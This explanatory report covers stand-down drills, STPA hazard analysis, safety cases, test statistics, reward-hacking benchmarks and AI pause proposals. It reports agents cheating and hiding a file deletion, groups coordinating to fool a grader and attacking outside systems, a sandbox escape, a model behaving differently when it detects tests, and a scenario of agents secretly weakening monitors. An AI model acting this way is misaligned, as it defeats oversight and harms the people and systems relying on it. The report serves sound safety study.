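An organisation can find many of these problems in advance by practising shutdowns. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill". The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. It repeats the drill with agents working as a team. The article argues that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop when ordered.

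In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes how a broadband provider could run such a drill. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a message waiting to go to a supplier. The employee withdraws permission halfway through. Because a green light on the control panel doesn't count as proof, someone then checks independently whether the waiting actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

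The health-device company could run this drill on a copy of its website, with all twenty coding agents busy and a database change half finished. The company should measure how long the whole group takes to stop, including the slowest delegated task, and then check that it can repair the database. The Eurasia Review article recommends reassessing after adding any model, tool or permission, or changing how tasks are delegated, since each could create a path that the last drill did not cover.

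Passing the drills would show that the company can stop this group, in this configuration, within the measured time. It would give weaker evidence about rare faults. If all twenty drills succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. After sixty successes without a failure, it could still be as high as about 5%.

A drill in which the agents have no reason to resist is also a poor test of whether people could stop agents that do. The company could make the drill harder by giving the agents an unfinished task and a strong instruction to complete it. It could also hide a spare credential in the shared notes file, as the July agents had left keys in the package store, and see whether the responders find it before an agent does. These tests need an isolated copy of the system, where a failed stop can't hurt anyone. Success with today's agents would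 still not show that people could stop more capable ones, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

The drill should include the company's staff as well as its software. Employees need to practise running essential services without the agents, for example by fixing an urgent website fault by hand. If nobody can do that, a supervisor who sees a worrying alert may wait too long to stop the agents, knowing that stopping them also means leaving customers without a working website.

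## Showing that a group of agents is safe enough

A successful stand-down drill is evidence only that people can stop the group. Before the health-device company lets twenty coding agents change its live website, it also needs evidence that this group, with these tools and supervisors, will cause a particular harm no more often than the company can accept. Nobody can test a safety claim unless it specifies the harm, the set-up and the acceptable rate.

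Testing each agent separately does not provide this evidence, because changes that pass on their own, such as the page of purchases and the name lookup, can expose customers when combined. Franco and Gershenson's proof shows that a list of individually approved agents cannot fix this. Single-agent tests also leave out what the agents share, such as the notes file, the test system and a supervisor with four minutes for each change. The company therefore has to study the agents, their shared resources and the supervisor together, starting with what could go wrong.

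### Finding hazards with STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, not just of parts. For example, a train whose doors and motor both work can still pull away with its doors open if nobody designed the controls to prevent it. The method suits groups of agents because coordination can fail even when each agent does acceptable work.

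STPA has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises. For the software team, they might go like this:

1. The analyst names the losses the company refuses to accept, such as a stranger learning what a customer bought for a heart condition. The analyst then names the hazard that could lead to this loss, which is a live website where a partner can link a name to a purchase.
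2. The analyst draws the control structure. The supervisor approves releases, the orchestrator assigns tasks, the reviewing agent accepts or returns changes, and the release program puts them on the website. Logs, test results, verdicts and the orchestrator's summary carry information back to the supervisor.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Here, the supervisor approves the name lookup while the page of purchases is live.
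4. The analyst works out the causes. The reviewing agent saw only the lookup. The orchestrator's summary put the two changes under different tasks. The supervisor took "approved" to mean that the lookup was safe alongside everything else on the site.

The release program must therefore refuse any change that uses personal data until a check has compared what the change reveals with what the live site and the other waiting changes reveal. None of the causes is a fault in a coding agent, so buying better coding agents would not have met this requirement.

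Engineers can turn such requirements into rules that software enforces. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an adaptation of STPA in which developers refine safety requirements into limits on where information may flow and in what order agents may use tools. In the software team, one rule would keep the release program unavailable until the comparison had run.

Researchers have also applied STPA to people who supervise AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines, among other actions, a software engineer's decision to shut down a model. The engineer can cause a hazard by not shutting down a model that has stopped responding, or by waiting until it has refused several commands. Shutting down a model that is working normally can also cause a hazard, because people may depend on it.

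*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. It found hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed with unresolved errors. It also says that the cost of STPA, not doubt about its value, limits its use.

An STPA is only as complete as the diagram it is based on. An analyst studying OpenAI's test environment before July would have found the danger of the message board only by drawing the package store as a path between agents. The method also produces no probabilities, so the company can use it to identify what to prevent but not to estimate how often the prevention will fail.

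### A safety case for the software team

The company could set out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the group is safe enough for this use. The argument might begin with the claim that there is less than a 1% chance that, over the next sixty working days, the group's changes will let an outsider link a customer's name to a purchase. Several narrower claims would support this one.

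| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot read live customer data themselves | Attacks on the gate by testers, and a list of every credential | A route that nobody listed |
| No release combines with the rest of the site to expose a purchase | Tests of the comparison check with planted pairs of changes | The check does not recognise that a change affects personal data, or the exposure takes three changes |
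| Staff will remove any exposure before an outsider uses it | Timed drills | Nobody notices, because the website works normally |
| The evidence still applies after an update | New tests whenever a model, tool or permission changes | An update that nobody recorded |

The claim about combined releases is the weakest step. If the company plants 30 harmful pairs and the check catches them all, the check could still miss almost 10% of such pairs, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to the kinds of pair that engineers thought to plant. The claim about removing exposures does little to make up for missed pairs, because a partner who quietly looks up customers triggers no error message.

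STPA can help find gaps in an argument like this. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to the scenario in a published sketch of a safety case and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also observes that the leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but don't detail any structured way of finding hazards.

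A clear argument can still have a false premise. OpenAI had written down the assumption that its model could not reach the live internet, and in September it found that the assumption was false. Having the assumption in writing let OpenAI see which argument had failed.

### What clean test runs can show

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure in one run. If runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

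*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 3,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Even at that rate, a company that deploys 1,000 agents for one independent run each has about a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The 63% figure is a risk that the tests have not ruled out, not a forecast, because the true rate could be far below the ceiling, or even zero. To bring this figure down to 5% by testing alone, the company would need about 58,000 clean runs.

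These calculations assume independent runs, but runs aren't independent when agents interact. Suppose the 3,000 runs came from 150 tests of a team of twenty. If the agents in a team always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 150 independent observations, and the ceiling would rise to 2%. If the correlation between teammates were 0.3, the runs would be equivalent to about 450 independent ones under the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, and the ceiling would be roughly 0.7%.

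Dependence also affects whether agents fail together. If a thousand agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the average number of failures is one, whether the agents are independent or are copies that always act alike. The chance of any failure is 63% if they are independent and only 0.1% if they are copies, but if one copy fails, they all do. A company that could easily repair one agent's damage might not survive a thousand agents doing the same thing in the same hour.

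Worse, the failure rate can change when agents work together. The agents in Vaid's teams rarely cheated after seeing only honest work, but nearly all did after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. A rate measured on agents working alone therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in a group where one agent has already cheated.

Each test therefore has to be a run of the whole group from a clean state. For the software team, that could be a simulated working day with all twenty agents, the reviewing agent and the shared files. After 300 simulated days without an exposure, the ceiling on the chance of an exposure would be about 1% per day. At that rate, the chance of at least one exposure in sixty working days would be 45%, far above the 1% in the safety case. To support its claim by testing alone, the company would need almost 18,000 simulated days without an exposure, or more than two million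 changes.

No company that size will run so many tests, so most of the support for the safety claim has to come from elsewhere. For example, a release program that cannot publish certain combinations of data removes a class of failures. The tests then only have to show that the program blocks those combinations, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for rare failures.

### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

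Some of the most useful public figures on individual agents come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published results for 20 models. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

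*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so a gap of a few points between two models may be chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance.

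Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers. It publishes the results for each model, which makes it easier for others to check for favouritism.

The rates also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and that Grok is at 78%. A buyer can conclude from both tests that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Grok, but can't expect either test's rates to hold in its own office.

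Part of the difficulty is recognising when an agent has cheated. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known opportunities to cheat in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a model read the full record of each run. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

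Gray Swan's score describes one agent in one run. It doesn't measure whether the agent would copy a teammate's accepted cheat, warn the others, or follow an orchestrator that told it to cheat. A low score also doesn't mean that a group will rarely cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. If each of the twenty coding agents met one opportunity a day and acted independently, a rate of 0.8% would give a 15% chance of at least one cheat that day, and a rate of 4.1% would give a 57% chance. This calculation no longer applies after the first cheat, because the other agents may see it and be influenced by it.

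Gray Swan could measure this by running the same scenarios twice with a shared record of other agents' work, once with an accepted cheat in the record and once without. A buyer would learn more about a team from the difference between the two rates than from either rate alone.

Cheating can also become more dangerous even if its rate stays steady. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful.

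### When models recognise the test

Test results are good evidence about real work only if the model behaves the same way in both. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its chain of thought, the model wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

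A model that recognises a test might behave exactly as it would in real work. But the test can no longer distinguish a model that generally behaves well from one that does so only when it thinks it is being tested.

In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of 3,000 tests at random, only 1,500 clean runs are informative, and the ceiling on its failure rate doubles to 0.2%. That would be manageable, but recognition is unlikely to be random. A scenario with an unguarded password and a convenient excuse to use it probably looks more like a test than a request to fix a button does. The informative runs would therefore mostly cover routine tasks, and the company could end up with almost no evidence about whether the model would misuse a password.

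Groups add a further problem because one agent that suspects a test can write its suspicion in the shared notes file, and all twenty agents may then behave as if someone were watching. The July agents similarly decided together that a grader would read their records, but that belief led them to look for ways to fool it.

The health-device company can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. It could copy last month's tasks, code and messages into an isolated system, add one harmful pair of changes and let the group work through the month again. It should also compare the results with records of real work, where the agents have less reason to suspect a test. If the agents ask for extra access twice a day on the live site but never in the copy, the copy is not a good substitute.

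### Outside evaluators

A company that writes its own safety case chooses which weaknesses to look for, and an outside evaluator may think of others. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of its models sabotaging its work.

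This is stronger evidence than a public benchmark score because the evaluator tested the actual safeguards around the agents. But the test covered only the systems the company opened up, and a few weeks of searching can't rule out further weaknesses. If a well-funded AI developer overlooked several holes in its own monitoring, the software team's safety case should assume that a seller of blood pressure monitors has too.

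Evaluators can also examine past failures, as METR did at OpenAI. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says Anthropic plans to invite METR to review its incidents, including three in which a Claude model began hacking outside systems during an evaluation. Whether developers should have to give outsiders such access is part of the political debate over slowing AI down.

### What incident reports miss about groups

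Incidents in real use avoid the problem of agents recognising that they are being tested, but somebody has to report them. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A model labelled 3.4% of them as severe and 73 as unauthorised communication. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. They are more useful as a list of things to test for.

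Mandatory reports could be more complete. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or employment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's September 2025 notice, *AI Act*, introduced draft guidance on how to do so. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of a malfunction include wrong classifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour.

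Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. Suppose one firm's agent ranks hospital patients by urgency and another firm's agent assigns beds from that ranking. If the agents interpret the scale differently, a seriously ill patient may wait for hours. Each system would still be working as its provider intended, so neither provider would have an obvious malfunction to report.

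Harm can also build up through many small events. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. They want the guidance to cover cumulative harm and interactions between systems, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents, not just providers.

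The gap they criticize is real, but better guidance would not close all of it. One of their examples is the rise in German petrol prices after pricing programs began reacting to each other. The Act doesn't list retail pricing as a high-risk area, so those sellers would probably have had nothing to report under Article 73, however the Commission defined an incident. But the Act's own definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers an incident that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", which leaves the Commission some room to include chains of events.

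The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk take a broader view. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system. Applying this approach to incident reports would cover a group run by one company, but it would work less well for the two hospital agents, because each provider may have only half of the record.

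How the final guidance treats groups remains unsettled. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final text since. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027. The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines those systems but not Article 73, so it is also unclear how much providers must report before then.

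According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, using a template specific to them. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

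A useful report on a group of agents would list every agent and provider involved, the channels they shared and the order of events, including steps that looked harmless at the time. The hospital could then match the two providers' records and find that one agent used 1 for the most urgent patients while the other used it for the least urgent.

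## Pausing, pacing and carrying on: what each proposal means

Safety cases, security tests and shutdown drills take time, and developers may finish a stronger model before their staff have checked the last one. Some researchers, politicians and company heads therefore want to stop or slow AI development, but they often use the same words for different plans. In September 2026, news reports described the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as calling for a slowdown, but both wrote that they did not mean stopping.

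A pause here means a halt to developing stronger AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing that development. A conditional limit is a halt that lasts only until the developer demonstrates specified safeguards. People use "pause" for proposals of all three kinds.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task | Weaker AI, including today's | Governments | Scientists broadly agree it can be safe, and the public strongly supports it |
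| General halt | Training anything stronger than the best current models | Use of existing models | Developers, or governments if developers refuse | A date, or proof of safety |
| Slower pace | Nothing permanently, but new models have to wait | Training, research and sales | Developers at first, then governments | Safety work catches up |
| Halt triggered by failed tests | Work related to the dangerous ability | Everything else | Whoever runs and judges the tests | Adequate precautions are in place |
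| One company's temporary stop | Whatever the company chooses | Its other work, and all its rivals' work | The company | The company is satisfied |

The ban in the table comes from an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. In 2023 the institute called for a general halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A time-limited halt can end before anyone has solved the problem, while a ban that waits for scientific agreement could last indefinitely.

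*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop the related work and notify the other developers, which would then stop similar work too. All of them would resume once they had studied the danger and put precautions in place. In an expert survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That leaves open how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, and a real scheme would probably run into disagreement over this.

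Under most of these plans, the health-device company could keep its twenty coding agents. The plans would mainly affect when it could buy better ones.

### OpenAI's halts in training

A single "pause" can involve several separate decisions, as OpenAI's did. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

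Besides rebuilding its sandboxes and networks, OpenAI used the time to build a multi-stage monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also worked on its training methods, for example by improving the reward models, which score behaviour during training, so that they catch more unsafe actions. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

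On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "critical" hacking ability under its own safety framework. Many Astra jobs therefore stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. The largest run had to wait for more evidence that the models were aligned. This last restriction was a conditional limit, though OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it was met.

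The second stop, after the September escape, also covered internal use of the most capable models. Three weeks after training and internal use resumed, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A company that waited until outside testers found nothing might never restart, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI made that decision alone, and it says the September stop put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

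### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

That is why many people inside the companies want a slowdown that applies to everyone. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

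The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with different views could sign it. Mowshowitz quotes several signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. By a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The number of signatories later rose to nearly 1,400, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

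Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, thinks the letter understates the danger. The letter says society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that readers will take this to mean agents breaking out of test systems, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. He also sees little use in security measures against AI that can rapidly improve itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but considers it a concession needed to get so many senior people to sign.

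### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls on companies to slow down now. His two reasons are that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and that the July incident showed how a group of agents can turn to attacking others. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

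Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Today's models deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three parts, which need not happen in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outsiders such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and OpenAI said it would follow.
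- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranks the options. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

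In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together without waiting for new laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that companies don't need legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a leading model much more capable.

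Global coordination looks much further away. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked for binding US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. Companies would have to assess a leading model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not just when they release it. Regulators could block a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, though Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

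Such a wait could reduce the number of model generations a company produces each year. Suppose a model has to work on its successor for 120 days. If each new model starts this work at once, the company produces about three generations a year. With a 90-day wait, each generation takes 210 days and the company produces fewer than two a year. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

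Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule on itself. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and dozens of engineers have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

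Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing new products. The article accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

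Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells AI models and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Some investors accuse the leading companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

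### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's objection

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed conditional limits for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and allow that limit to rise as confidence in safety grows. The second would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI, but argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

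OpenAI also sells models, and shared standards would keep less cautious rivals from gaining an advantage over it. The standards would bind OpenAI too, so the choice of measure matters.

Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually track its logarithm, which they call the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ,

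where *N* is the number of tokens in a test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number will stay informative while ordinary benchmarks go out of date. On OpenAI's test text, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. He acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would therefore have trouble choosing a loss threshold before seeing what a model below it can do.

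Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that the measure misses too much. It covers pretraining, but developers can then make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's older models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index:

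| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure. They might also get around the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat when the rewards are faulty. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have affected them.

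Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, data on how much AI speeds up AI research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

His figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Altman and Brockman's proposal, which would also use other evaluations. Even with those evaluations, Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, one company's loss would be hard to compare with another's, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

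### Supporters of a halt

Supporters of a halt argue that these plans leave companies building systems that nobody knows how to control. These supporters include David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, and the MIRI researchers who drafted a proposed international agreement. The drafters argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, and would track AI chips to verify that members comply. People could keep using current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue safely. The drafters belong to an organisation that exists to warn about the dangers of uncontrolled AI, so they have an institutional interest in the argument, though not one in selling AI.

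Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. If that reading is right, the health-device company might have to give up its coding agents after all, although the bill's name suggests a ban on something that does not exist yet. Sanders and Casar also have a political interest, since they need voters' support.

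In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's waiting period targets nearly the same practice but would slow it down rather than forbid it.

Some people who fear a catastrophe want a limit short of a ban. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He told CBS News that he wanted companies to agree not to enter dangerous territory without transparent outside audits (*Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). This would be a conditional limit, and someone other than the developer would check whether the condition was met.

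### Carrying on

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put institutions ahead of any limit on the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to be determined by how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and building societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. For the health-device company, resilience would include being able to restore its data and serve customers after an attack, no matter whose agents carried it out.

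In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet. One of their concerns was inequality.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the most prominent defender of developing AI at full speed. In September 2026 he said that safety is an engineering problem and that developers don't have to choose between speed and safety. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a halt would threaten its sales, and it also sells safety products for agents. Huang thinks developers should improve safeguards and models at the same time. Amodei and Altman also want better safeguards, but they think developers should sometimes delay models until those safeguards are ready.

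## Can engineering replace a pause? The argument premise by premise

If developers can improve safeguards and models at the same time, as Huang believes, they have no need to stop. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People can find the dangerous failures of agent groups before those failures do serious harm.
2. Known safeguards, fully applied, would prevent or contain the failures.
3. Safeguards can improve as fast as the capabilities they have to contain.
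4. Developers will apply the safeguards without an outside limit on their pace.

The conclusion that nobody needs to pause depends on all four premises being true. Someone who is 80% sure of each one and treats them as independent should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴). The premises probably aren't independent, because a company that applies its safeguards carefully is also more likely to notice a failure early, so the right figure could be higher. The case for a pause also needs several things to be true, and a person can reasonably doubt both arguments.

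### Finding failures before they do serious harm

Testers sometimes find dangerous behaviour early. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its July incident while comparing two test networks in 122 runs across seven models. UK AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour so that people can address it before more capable models are widely used.

The agents were already acting on the live internet when the institute found out. CyberScoop reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access but did not anticipate how severe the behaviour would be. One reason the agents did not do more harm is that a human maintainer rejected the malicious code.

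OpenAI had more warning but made less use of it. War on the Rocks stresses that the agents' forbidden messages were visible inside the company from May, but that nobody understood their significance until after the July attack.

Defenders of the engineering approach can reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI has since repaired many of the weaknesses. That reply holds only if future failures are also small and visible at first. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, doubts they will be. In a personal essay in August, she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

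Cotra's reason is that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automatic grader. A later group that wanted to fool people could keep itself running secretly inside an AI company, weaken the monitors and recruit newer models as the company built them. She thinks the leading models will probably be able to start such a hidden operation within about six months of her essay. She adds that companies might cover up such problems.

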